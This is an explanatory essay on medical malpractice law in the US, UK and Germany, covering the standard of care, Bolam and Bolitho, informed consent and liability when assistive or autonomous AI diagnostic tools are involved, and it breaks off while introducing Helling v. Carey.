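# Medical malpractice, accepted practice and liability for AI diagnostic tools

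## What a patient has to prove

Medical malpractice, or medical negligence, is careless treatment by a doctor, nurse, hospital or other care provider that injures a patient. It falls under tort law, the branch of civil law that requires people who wrongfully harm others to pay compensation. The injured patient who sues is the claimant (the plaintiff, in American usage), and the clinician or hospital is the defendant. The court decides whether the defendant owes money, and how much. Other bodies handle punishment and decisions about the doctor's licence.

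To win, the patient must prove four things: a duty to use the skill and care that members of the profession commonly have, a breach of that duty, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and "resulting loss or damage". A California appeal court listed these elements in 2015, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 500. Medical Negligence* (2024) repeats them for trial judges. Other American states word the list differently, and judges in England and Germany consider much the same questions. A patient who fails to prove even one of the four usually loses the whole claim.

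### The four elements

Whether a doctor owed the patient a duty of care is seldom in dispute. A doctor who takes part in evaluating or treating a patient owes that duty, even if the two never meet. *Medical Malpractice* (2025), a model jury instruction used by Massachusetts judges, illustrates the point. A radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) has a doctor-patient relationship with someone whose X-ray they have read, even if the two never speak. Mentioning a few symptoms to a doctor at a neighbourhood gathering does not create that relationship, and a hospital's chief of medicine does not have one with every patient in the hospital merely because of their rank.

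Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, the level of care that the clinician legally owes the patient. Courts set that level largely by asking what competent peers would accept, and most of the argument in a malpractice trial is about what that level is. Under the Massachusetts jury instruction, it is the skill and care of the average qualified doctor in the same specialty, not the best care possible. Jurors apply the standard as it stood on the day of treatment to the facts that the doctor knew or should have known then. In diagnosis, this means that a doctor who should have ordered another test cannot plead ignorance of what it would have revealed. Evidence that another doctor would have acted differently does not by itself prove breach, because more than one course of action can be acceptable.

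To decide causation, jurors ask whether the same harm would have happened without the negligence. If it would have, the claim fails, however bad the care was. The negligence need not be the only cause or even the main one. Nearly every malpractice case involves at least two causes, the doctor's lapse and the illness that brought the patient in. If foreseeability is disputed, the patient must also show that the injury was of a foreseeable type.

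Damage means the patient's losses, such as medical bills, reduced earning capacity, pain, disfigurement or the loss of a bodily function. The doctor pays only for the harm that the negligence added to the patient's existing illness. If a frail patient suffers more from the negligence than a healthy one would have, the doctor pays for the larger injury. The patient's own carelessness can reduce the award. In Massachusetts, a patient who was more at fault than the doctor recovers nothing, but the doctor must prove the patient's fault.

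### Burden of proof, experts and who decides

The patient must prove all four elements, and in American courts the threshold is "more likely than not". English judges apply the same threshold, which they call the "balance of probabilities". It is lower than the criminal standard, but an even chance does not meet it. California cases on causation require "something more than a '50-50 possibility'". If experts persuade a jury that a correct diagnosis would have given the patient a 60 per cent chance of escaping the injury, the patient ordinarily recovers for the whole injury, but at 50 per cent the patient recovers nothing. Software may make causation even harder to prove. Medical outcomes are already matters of probability, and a chapter on liability in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), edited by Solaiman and Cohen, warns that models whose workings nobody can readily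 follow will probably add to the difficulty.

German courts start from a stricter standard. According to Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025), a guide to court procedure, the judge must be practically certain, even if some doubt remains. A lower standard may apply to damage and causal links. German law also eases the patient's position by reversing the burden of proof in some cases. Kvirkvia's *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Medical Liability*, which compares American, German and English rules, gives two grounds for reversal: gross medical negligence, and harm from a risk fully within the provider's control. After a gross error, the German clinician has to show that the error did not cause the injury.

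Few jurors or judges can read a CT scan, so malpractice cases depend almost entirely on expert witnesses. According to *The Elusive Standard of Care* (2017), an article in a forensic psychiatry journal, the expert has to define the standard of care and give an opinion on whether the defendant met it. Jurors in Massachusetts may not look anything up or substitute their own idea of good care. Jurors in California determine the standard "based only on the testimony of the expert witnesses", under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025). The exceptions are narrow. A patient doesn't need an expert to explain that letting a nursing-home patient fall to the floor can break a bone, and a defendant's own admission of negligence can stand in for expert opinion.

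In many American states, a patient needs an affidavit of merit before a malpractice case can begin. This is a signed statement from a medical professional that there are reasonable grounds to believe negligence occurred. The requirement is meant to keep out frivolous suits, according to Jackson Kelly's *Supreme Court Rejects Affidavit of Merit Requirement* (2026). On January 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Delaware's version does not apply in federal court (SCOTUSblog, *Berk v. Choy*, 2026). Malpractice claims usually reach federal court only when the patient and doctor come from different states, so most patients still sue in state courts, under the state's own rules.

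Who weighs the evidence depends on the country. In the United States it is usually a jury, which often has to choose between two confident specialists, one hired by each side. In the United Kingdom a judge normally decides alone, after hearing experts instructed by the parties. Germany has no jury trials, according to the IADC Foundation's *Survey of International Litigation Procedures* (2014), and its judges rely on an expert whom the court appoints as an impartial assistant. A German patient may commission a private report, but Chambers notes that the court treats it as part of that side's pleadings. For its content to become expert evidence, the patient has to ask the court to appoint an independent expert to confirm it.

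Even in the United States, most malpractice cases never reach a jury, because a judge decides them on a point of law or the parties settle. Jury instructions still affect those settlements, since lawyers on both sides value a claim by what they think a jury would do with it.

### Why a bad outcome does not prove breach

Massachusetts jurors hear that a bad result, "standing alone, is not evidence of negligence". Under New Mexico's wording, a provider "does not guarantee a good medical result" (NMOneSource, *Health care provider not guarantor; poor results not breach of duty*). In *Day v. Johnson* (2011), the Colorado Supreme Court approved a similar sentence about judgements that turn out badly. It also held that the sentence does not make the test subjective, so a doctor's belief in the decision is not enough to escape liability.

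Treatment can injure a patient without negligence, as the standard emergency drug for stroke shows. Most strokes come from a clot. Tissue plasminogen activator, or t-PA, dissolves clots but also makes bleeding more likely. *Medicolegal Considerations with Intravenous Tissue Plasminogen Activator in Stroke* gives the results of the American trial that established the treatment. Among patients who received t-PA within three hours, 6.4 per cent had a symptomatic brain bleed, against 0.6 per cent of those on placebo. Yet the treated patients were 32 per cent more likely to have little or no disability three months later, and slightly fewer of them died (17 per cent against 21, a difference that could be chance). A doctor who gives t-PA to a suitable patient, in time and at the right dose, will sometimes cause a bleed without breaching any duty to the patient.

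Negligence without harm is probably more common, though it leaves less trace. A radiologist might hurry through a scan and miss something any competent colleague would have seen. If a second radiologist rereads the images an hour later and corrects the report, and the patient gets the right care with no ill effect, there was a breach but no damage, so the patient has no claim. *Malpractice in Radiology* puts the rate of error at about 4 per cent of readings, with most errors minor or corrected before they can injure anyone. Not all of those errors would count as negligent, because competent radiologists make some of them too.

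The law took this form partly because medicine cannot promise results, and partly because doctors fought for it. *The Elusive Standard of Care* traces the American history. In the middle third of the nineteenth century, the states had repealed their licensing laws, trained doctors competed with homeopaths and hydropaths, and courts sometimes treated medical care as a contract. A contract claim depends on whether the patient got the agreed outcome, while a tort claim depends on whether the doctor went about the work properly. By the end of the century, malpractice was firmly established as a tort. One historian attributes this largely to the profession's wish to set medical care apart from ordinary commerce. The change protected doctors from patients who complained only that a cure had failed. It also required professional standards to exist, and exposed doctors to claims from any patient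 who could show a lapse from them.

Germany reached a similar position within contract law. A 2013 statute, the Patients' Rights Act, wrote the treatment contract into the civil code. Under that contract the clinician promises treatment, according to slides on the site of the AWMF, the umbrella body of Germany's medical societies. Those provisions are in the German Civil Code's *Title 8. Service contract and similar contracts*. Builders come under *Title 9. Contract to produce a work and similar contracts*, which obliges a contractor "to produce the promised work". A German surgeon therefore owes the patient a properly conducted operation, not a particular result. A clinician anywhere can still guarantee a cure, and New Mexico judges leave out the sentence about guarantees if the jury could find that the doctor made one.

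### Assistive and autonomous tools

Some diagnoses now involve software, and the important question for liability is whether a clinician reviews the case before anyone acts on the output. A clinician does so with an assistive tool, but an autonomous tool makes the diagnosis or decision without that review.

BriefCase, from the Israeli company Aidoc, is assistive. One version checks head CT scans for suspected bleeding inside the skull, according to the regulator's record reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase* (2022). A clearance letter from the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, describes how such a product works, using a sister version that looks for brain aneurysms. The software analyses each scan in parallel with the ordinary reading. If it suspects an aneurysm, the scan moves up the queue and the specialist gets a pop-up with a deliberately poor-quality preview image, which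 does not mark the finding and carries a caption warning against diagnostic use. Clinicians who receive the alert remain responsible for viewing the full images, and scans stay in the queue even if the software finds nothing. In testing on 544 cases, the aneurysm version flagged 87.8 per cent of those with an aneurysm and correctly did not flag 91.6 per cent of those without.

IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore (Digital Diagnostics, *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore formerly known as IDx-DR*), is an autonomous system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. A doctor uploads the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months (Retinal Physician, *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*). No clinician has to interpret the image, so a family doctor's practice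 can use it. If the software wrongly recommends waiting 12 months, no clinician has misread anything, so the claimant lacks the error that would normally be the breach.

The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies software for billing. It has a middle class, "augmentative", for software that produces something like a risk score without interpreting it, and three autonomous levels. At the lowest autonomous level, a doctor must still accept or reject the software's recommendation, while at the highest, the software starts treatment and continues unless a doctor intervenes. A patient therefore can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether a doctor looked at the scan.

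### The invented case

In a hypothetical case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving t-PA, the treating doctor must rule out a bleed, which the drug would make worse, so she orders a head CT. The radiologist reports no bleed, but there is one. The doctor gives the drug, the bleeding spreads, and the patient survives with permanent brain damage. The damages are $1,000,000, a round figure chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

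The case has three versions. In the first, nobody used AI. In the second, an assistive tool analysed the scan and also found nothing. In the third, the tool flagged a bleed, and the radiologist knew of the flag but still reported no bleed.

The patient is invented, but the facts resemble a scenario that researchers have presented to mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants that included a missed brain bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later experiment with 282. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the team chose radiology because AI is further along there than in other parts of medicine.

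AI software flags some of the intracranial haemorrhages (ICH, bleeds inside the skull) that doctors miss, and misses others. In the multicentre study *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the software flagged, and caught all 45 that the software missed. Trainees in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* also missed 12, but the software flagged only six of them. A flag by itself is weak evidence. The software in the multicentre study raised a false alarm on 12.65 per cent of scans without a bleed, against 0.17 per cent for the radiologists, so a radiologist who uses such a tool gets used to dismissing its flags.

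In all three versions, the radiologist owed the patient a duty even though they had never met, and the loss is $1,000,000. Causation will be disputed in all three, because the patient was already bleeding before receiving the drug. The radiologist's experts will argue that much of the brain damage would have happened anyway, and the patient's experts must persuade the jury that a correct report would, more likely than not, have prevented the harm claimed. The versions differ in the evidence on breach, which is the information the radiologist had when signing the report.

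## Finding the standard that competent peers would accept

To decide whether the radiologist in the invented case breached a duty, a court has to know what a competent radiologist would have done with that scan. Judges and jurors first identify the defendant's specialty and the circumstances of the treatment. They then hear experts from that specialty describe what its members do or would accept, and decide whether the defendant's conduct falls within that description.

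What the law expects of a doctor depends on the circumstances. In *EXP v Barker*, Lord Justice Irwin (2017) describes a brain scan that an English consultant neuroradiologist, a specialist in images of the brain and nerves, reviewed in April 1999. He did not report an aneurysm, a weak bulge in the wall of an artery. Twelve years later an aneurysm burst, leaving the patient with lasting disabilities. Both sides agreed that a neuroradiologist looks first for whatever the request form asks about, and that a reasonably skilled one then makes a general survey, which includes the arteries at the base of the brain. The standard therefore covered the artery, although the form had not mentioned it.

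### Why one responsible body of opinion is enough

The British rule began in Scotland with *Hunter v Hanley* in 1955. A patient sued after a hypodermic needle broke while a doctor was using it. Lord President Clyde, Scotland's senior judge, held that diagnosis and treatment leave ample room for honest disagreement. To prove negligence, a patient must show that the doctor failed in a way that no doctor of ordinary skill would if acting with ordinary care.

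The word "no" makes this a demanding test. In *James McGraw v Greater Glasgow Health Board*, Lord Clark (2022) applied it to a radiologist who had allegedly misread the scans of a man who then lost an eye in cancer surgery. He was ruling only on whether the written claim was adequate, and he allowed wording that differed from Lord Clyde's. But he held that a claimant fails the test if any ordinarily competent consultant radiologist, exercising ordinary care, would have done the same.

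England adopted the same approach in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a High Court case that a jury decided. In August 1954 John Bolam, a salesman with depression, received electro-convulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a convulsion. Dr Allfrey gave the treatment without a relaxant drug. Nurses supported Bolam's jaw and stood on either side of him in case he fell, but nobody restrained his limbs. The convulsion drove the heads of both thigh bones through the hip sockets. Bolam argued that the hospital should have given him the drug or else held him down, and should have warned him of the risk.

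Bolam's own expert, Dr Randall, had given relaxants to every patient since 1953. Under questioning, he agreed that a large body of competent doctors did not, and that he could not say a doctor fell below the standard merely by leaving the drug out. The hospital's witnesses thought the drug, which required an anaesthetic, carried its own small risk of death. One doctor had seen a single fracture of this kind in 50,000 patients. The hospital's consultant knew of eight deaths after the therapy, at least five of them in patients who had received relaxants and only one in a patient who had not. Nobody could tell from these counts which treatment was safer without knowing how many patients had received each. Randall was more critical of the failure to restrain Bolam, which he called foolhardy, but he accepted that some competent doctors believed restraint made fractures more likely.

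Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor who follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body" of colleagues in the same field is not negligent. The jurors did not have to decide which practice was better. McNair added that a doctor could not persist with an old technique against substantially the whole of informed opinion, and gave the example of a surgeon who refused to believe in antiseptics. The hospital's practice did not go against informed opinion in this way, and the jury found for the hospital.

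The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the rule to judges in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, reported in 1984. Wikipedia's *Maynard v West Midlands Regional HA* gives the facts. A patient had symptoms of tuberculosis, but her two consultants thought she might have Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that needs early treatment. They operated to take a tissue sample without waiting for the results of a sputum test. Even when done properly, the operation carried a risk to a nerve that serves the voice box. The nerve was damaged, and the patient turned out to have tuberculosis. The trial judge preferred the expert who criticised the operation, and found negligence. Lord Scarman held that this preference was not enough to establish negligence. The claim failed because responsible doctors supported the decision to operate, however persuasive the opposing expert had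 been.

If the law required doctors to follow the majority of their peers, every doctor in the minority would be negligent, including those whose methods the profession later adopted. Judges would also have to settle disputes that specialists had not. Because the law instead accepts the practice of a responsible minority, a patient injured by a method most doctors would have avoided may receive no compensation. Since *Bolitho*, a House of Lords decision of the late 1990s, a court may in rare cases reject a professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

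### What the doctor has to mention

McNair told the jury to judge Bolam's complaint about the missing warning by the same standard as the rest of the case, and British courts mostly judged warnings that way for decades. The UK Supreme Court ended this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a Scottish appeal about childbirth in which Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) gave the main judgment.

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was a little over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not tell her that diabetic women run a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis in a vaginal birth. The chance of grave harm to the baby was very small, and the obstetrician thought that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulders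 stuck and the umbilical cord was wholly or partly blocked for 12 minutes. The boy has cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts applied the professional practice test and rejected the claim because two experts defended the obstetrician's decision not to mention the risk.

The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. It held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. Other doctors' opinions cannot settle whether a risk is material, because how much risk to run is the patient's own decision and may depend on things outside medicine.

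The judgment left some doubt about who decides which alternatives are "reasonable". Lords Hamblen and Burrows (2023), in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, resolved it in favour of the profession. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, was in a Scottish hospital with fluid around his heart and a possible diagnosis of pericarditis, inflammation of the sac that encloses it. On 3 April 2012 a cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, reviewed his latest heart ultrasound and went to see him. Because he told her he had no chest pain and the diagnosis was unclear, she neither prescribed nor discussed an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. The hospital sent him home on 6 April. He died the next day, after fluid had compressed his heart.

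The experts agreed that anti-inflammatories were standard treatment for pericarditis, but disagreed about whether to give them to a patient without pain. The family's expert, Dr Flapan, would have given the drug to reduce the inflammation and therefore the fluid. Dr Bloomfield, for the health board, saw no benefit without pain, and pointed to McCulloch's history of stomach trouble. No clinical trial had settled the matter, and the trial judge could not call either view unreasonable. Under the professional practice test, Labinjoh was therefore not negligent in not prescribing the drug. The family argued that she should still have told McCulloch about it and let him decide whether to take it.

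All five Supreme Court justices disagreed. Their judgment gives the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. The doctor considers four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports her. She must describe all four, including the ones she would not recommend, with their risks and benefits. She need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would consider one of them reasonable.

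The family's lawyer said that this took away much of the right to choose that Montgomery had won, and the complaint has some merit. If Flapan had been the cardiologist on the ward, McCulloch would presumably have heard about the drug, even though his own wishes would have been the same. The justices replied that the opposite rule would oblige doctors to offer treatments they thought clinically wrong, overload patients with information, and push cautious doctors into listing every conceivable option. These worries are more persuasive for fringe or dangerous treatments than for a common painkiller that a competent colleague would have prescribed.

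### Custom in American law

In an ordinary American negligence case, common practice in a trade is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may find that the whole trade was careless. For much of the twentieth century, doctors instead had a custom-based standard, under which their usual practice settled what the law required of them. The leading American torts textbook, begun by William Prosser, called the power to set their own legal standard a privilege "usually emphatically denied to other groups". *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) quotes this remark and gives recent examples of the rule. In 2018, Nebraska's Supreme Court located the standard in "the customary practices prevailing among reasonable and prudent physicians". A 2017 Wisconsin decision went further, stating that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

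Courts once judged doctors by local custom. Under the locality rule, a country doctor had to meet only the standard of doctors in similar communities. Massachusetts adopted a version in *Small v. Howard* (1880), a claim against a village doctor who had treated a serious wrist wound. The rule protected doctors who worked far from any hospital. It also made claims hard to bring, because local doctors rarely testified against a neighbour and outsiders could not say what the local practice was. Massachusetts's highest court abandoned the rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anaesthetist in New Bedford had given a dose that was normal there but larger than doctors used in Boston, about fifty miles away. The court compared the anaesthetist with the average member of the specialty, regardless of location, and allowed jurors to consider the resources available. Most states have made a similar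 change, at least for specialists, though some, including Tennessee, still refer to the same or a similar community.

A strict rule of custom would also make any doctor who followed a minority practice negligent. American courts avoid this with the "two schools of thought" rule, also called the respectable-minority rule. In 1953 a federal appeal court, applying Pennsylvania law, upheld the dismissal of a case in which experts disagreed about the best treatment. It said that letting jurors choose would let them decide "a medical question upon which the doctors are divided". In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later required that the treatment have the support of a considerable number of recognised and respected professionals in the field. Courts that speak of a respectable minority put more weight on who the supporters are than on how many there are.

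This resembles the Bolam test but works differently at trial. Under Maynard, an English judge cannot find negligence simply by preferring one responsible expert's opinion to another's. An American jury can usually believe the patient's expert, who says competent doctors accept only one course, and disbelieve the defence expert, who describes a second. The doctor's protection then depends on whether the jury accepts that the second school exists.

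### Whether doctors deserve the privilege

American courts and scholars have given two main reasons for the custom-based standard. The first is that jurors lack the knowledge to judge medical practice, so they should not be free to condemn a method that skilled doctors use everywhere. The second is that doctors, unlike manufacturers, can be trusted to put patients before profit when they set their own standards. In 1985 Arizona's Supreme Court used the second reason to explain why doctors may set their own standard but car designers may not.

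Peters, a law professor, advised the drafters of the American Law Institute's new Restatement, which replaces custom with what peers regard as competent. He rejects both reasons. On juries, he relies on studies that compare verdicts with the opinions of independent medical reviewers. Doctors win about half of the trials that the reviewers think the patient should have won. In cases that the reviewers rate as weak, juries disagree with them 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while reviewers disagree with one another 25 to 30 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that juries don't often find against doctors without good reason. It is weaker evidence that they could judge whether an accepted medical practice is itself adequate, because most of these trials were about whether one doctor had met a standard that experts described.

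Peters challenges the idea that doctors always put patients first by pointing to the way money affects medical decisions. Cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than those who do not, and doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order more of its tests. Some of the difference may come from honest belief in one's own methods, and a doctor who owns a scanner may have bought it because patients needed scans. Even so, the pattern makes it hard to assume that a practice is common because it is good for patients. Custom also lags behind research. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight control of blood sugar prevents many complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. A court that strictly followed custom would protect the doctors of the other three-quarters, and might hold liable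 a doctor who adopted a better method early.

His most practical objection is that experts seldom know what the custom is. A specialist knows her own hospital, her training and what colleagues tell her at conferences, but not what fraction of doctors across the country would have acted as the defendant did. One physician-lawyer has suggested that proving a custom would take a national survey. Many patients also differ too much for any usual practice to exist. So even in states whose courts officially follow the custom-based standard, judges often let experts testify that care was "acceptable" or "appropriate" without saying how common it was. English courts hear similar testimony under Bolam. By Peters's count, about 40 per cent of states used the language of reasonable care instead of custom by 2000.

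### A missed bleed and a scan that nobody ordered

In the invented case without AI, experts for both sides will agree that the accepted practice is to examine the head CT and report any bleed. The radiologist followed that practice but made a mistake in doing so. No school of thought favours reporting a visible bleed as absent, so the radiologist cannot use the defence that won Bolam's case for the hospital. Bolam challenged the hospital's method, and nobody accused Allfrey of carrying out the treatment clumsily.

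However, not every slip is negligent. In *Whitehouse v Jordan*, a 1981 forceps-delivery case that Lord Clark quotes, Lord Fraser held that an error is negligent if a reasonably competent professional acting with ordinary care would not have made it. Competent radiologists miss some bleeds, so the dispute in the invented case will be about how visible this one was.

In such a dispute, an English judge first decides what the scan showed, then whether a competent radiologist could have reported it as the defendant did. *Is It Always Negligent To Get It Wrong*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, describes the 2020 case *Brady v Southend*, in which two radiologists had interpreted a mass on abdominal CT scans as dead fatty tissue. The judge found that both were wrong, because the mass was probably an infection, but he relied on the defence's expert radiologist and held that neither was negligent.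 Both reports had been cautiously worded, unlike the invented radiologist's report of "no bleed".

Several English judges dislike applying the Bolam test to the reading of a scan or tissue slide, which lawyers call "pure diagnosis". The test suits a choice between treatments, where two experts can differ and both be reasonable, but *Clinical negligence claims*, a commentary by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports the view that a reading is simply right or wrong. In *Muller v Kings College Hospital*, according to the barristers' chambers 12KBW (2017), a pathologist examined a biopsy from a wound on a man's foot and diagnosed a non-malignant ulcer when it was a malignant melanoma. Mr Justice Kerr doubted that the test fitted a missed diagnosis, but an earlier Court of Appeal decision, *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, bound him to use it. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Brady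 v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020) recounts that he did so "with regret".

The rule in *Penney* could decide the hypothetical case in England. If a credible radiologist testifies that a careful colleague might have missed this bleed, the patient has to show that the opinion does not stand up to logical analysis. An American patient only has to persuade the jury that the patient's own expert is more believable.

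The defence's expert must also be independent. In *EXP v Barker*, two neuroradiologists testified about the same scan, and one saw an aneurysm where the other saw nothing abnormal. It emerged during the trial that the defence expert had trained the defendant for years and had written a paper with him, which neither had disclosed. The judge gave the expert's evidence much less weight and found the defendant negligent, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. Hindsight can also bias the patient's expert, because someone who knows where the bleeding occurred will find the abnormality on the original scan more easily than someone reading it for the first time.

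The treating doctor is in a better position than the radiologist. She ordered the CT that accepted practice requires, relied on a specialist's report, as doctors ordinarily do, and made no mistake of her own.

In a variation of this case, the patient arrives with a headache and no sign of a stroke, so accepted practice does not call for a scan. The doctor examines the patient carefully and sends them home without one. The patient has a bleed that a scan would have found, and it spreads and causes the same permanent brain damage.

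When a doctor carries out accepted practice correctly, the patient can complain only about the practice itself. Sheriff Walls (2025), in *James Gallagher v Jamie Clement*, rejected a claim of this kind against a Scottish dentist. The dentist had spent an hour trying and failing to remove a wisdom tooth, and the patient developed an abscess that needed hospital surgery. The patient argued that the dentist should first have taken a panoramic X-ray of the jaw instead of the smaller image he took. The patient's own expert admitted that practice varied widely, that no guidance dealt with particular teeth and that a panoramic X-ray carries about twice the radiation. The defence's expert did not have a panoramic machine at his practice. The sheriff found that dentists had no standard practice of taking the panoramic image and that, even if they had, an ordinarily competent dentist could have gone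 ahead without it.

The doctor who ordered no scan would have the same defence in Britain, and a stronger one in an American state that still treats custom as conclusive. The defence would hold even though a scan takes minutes and would have shown the bleed. The radiologist who missed a visible bleed has no such defence, although both patients suffered the same injury and both doctors may have been equally conscientious.

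## When a court can find accepted practice negligent

The doctor who sent the headache patient home without a scan did what her peers would have done. To win, the patient has to persuade a court that the practice itself is careless, however many doctors follow it. Outside medicine, American courts have allowed that argument for about a century.

The leading case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned two tugboats. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, in fair weather around midnight on the 8th. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The tugs would have taken shelter if they had received the radio weather warnings, but neither had a working receiver. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeal court,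 upheld a finding that the lack of working radios made the tugs unseaworthy.

According to the part of the opinion that Whitney reprints in *Economics 319*, only one line equipped its tugs with radios. The other owners, including the owner of these two tugs, relied on crews to bring their own, and the crews' sets on these tugs were out of order. But a reliable set cost little and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that courts must make the final decision because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

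Hand later expressed this reasoning as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under this test, going without a radio is clearly negligent when the potential loss is a loaded barge. Medical precautions are harder to assess because many carry risks of their own.

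### Expert opinion without a logical basis

British courts protect a doctor if a responsible body of colleagues supports the doctor's practice. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) settled what a judge may do when the colleagues' view makes no sense. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a commentary in a Singapore law journal, gives the facts. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Twice in one afternoon he turned white and struggled for breath, and each time the nurses called Dr Horn, the senior paediatric registrar. She did not come, and the junior doctor she had asked to go instead apparently never got the message. Half an hour after the second episode, Patrick's airway became blocked and his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died.

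The health authority admitted that Horn should have attended or sent someone, but denied that this would have changed anything. Only a breathing tube, inserted before the final episode, would have prevented the cardiac arrest. Horn testified that she would not have inserted one, and the trial judge believed her. The family could therefore win only if not inserting a tube would have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have intubated Patrick after the second episode. Three said that his symptoms did not suggest approaching respiratory failure, so a tube would have been inappropriate. The judge thought the argument that the tube was the safe choice had merit, but he dismissed the claim because acting on that argument would, in his view, have meant replacing the experts' views with his own.

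The House of Lords agreed with him. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a professional opinion must have a logical basis, and that a judge may reject one that "cannot be logically supported at all". He expected this to happen "very seldom", because the sincere view of a competent expert is nearly always reasonable. In Patrick's case, the three experts' reason was that doctors would have had to anaesthetise a two-year-old and put him on a ventilator, which has its own dangers.

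*The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that five specialists had already given the judge a logical basis for finding negligence, and that choosing between witnesses is a judge's ordinary work. The criticism has some merit, but *Maynard* would have very little effect if a judge could find negligence whenever one side's logic seemed better.

Browne-Wilkinson cited one case in which a doctor lost, *Hucks v Cole* (1968). The doctor knew that a patient's septic sores contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning, but did not give penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The Court of Appeal still upheld a finding of negligence, because the doctor had knowingly run a grave risk that was easy and cheap to avoid. His other example was a Hong Kong case about solicitors, whose practices judges may feel better qualified to criticise.

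Few patients have succeeded in this way since. *Trumping Bolam* (Mulheron, 2010) gives 14 examples of cases in which courts weighed the risks and benefits of a practice and found no breach. In one case that a patient won, in 2004, a hospital had discharged him although he had several risk factors for heart disease and could not tolerate an exercise test. The judge thought the balance was "overwhelmingly" in favour of a further scan. The argument probably works more often than reported judgments suggest, since a hospital whose own experts cannot explain a practice has good reason to settle.

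A more recent claim succeeded against a GP whose patient had signs of pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection that can damage the reproductive organs. According to Temple Garden Chambers' *The importance of medical investigations and medico legal impartiality* (2026), the patient's expert said no responsible GP would have omitted a pelvic examination, while the defence's expert thought the examination was a matter of clinical judgement because the infection was clearing up. Mondaq's *Hobson v Hammond and another* reports that the judge found for the patient on the professional practice test alone. She added that the GP would have lost anyway because the defence expert's reasoning was illogical. A former footballer also won a claim over an arthroscopy, keyhole surgery on a joint. The court found that without the surgery he would have been free of pain and able to play at a high level for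 three to five years. 1 Crown Office Row's *Three lessons from ex-footballer’s successful clinical negligence claim* (2026) treats the case as a reminder that accepted practice can still be negligent.

Claims tend to fail when the omitted precaution has a drawback for the patient. Bevan Brittan's *LXLP v St George's University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* describes a 2026 decision about a pregnant woman who carried group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can infect newborn babies. Her doctors gave her the antibiotic erythromycin but did not add penicillin. Mr Justice Kimblin found this logical because there were good reasons not to disturb the other bacteria in the genital tract.

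Parklane Plowden's *Bolitho Arguments The devil is in the expert evidence* describes a patient with diabetes and a dangerously poor blood supply to one foot. Doctors operated on the nerves that control the blood vessels without first taking an angiogram, an image of the arteries. The patient accepted that responsible doctors supported this, and argued on appeal only that their view was illogical. The appeal failed because there had been no clear best option and no expert evidence undermined the doctors' reasoning. The court described the burden of proving such an argument as "a heavy one".

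### Helling v. Carey and the price of a test

In the United States, the Supreme Court of Washington went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling first saw her ophthalmologists in 1959 for short-sightedness, and they fitted contact lenses. From 1963 she returned repeatedly with irritation, which they put down to the lenses. In October 1968 Dr Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

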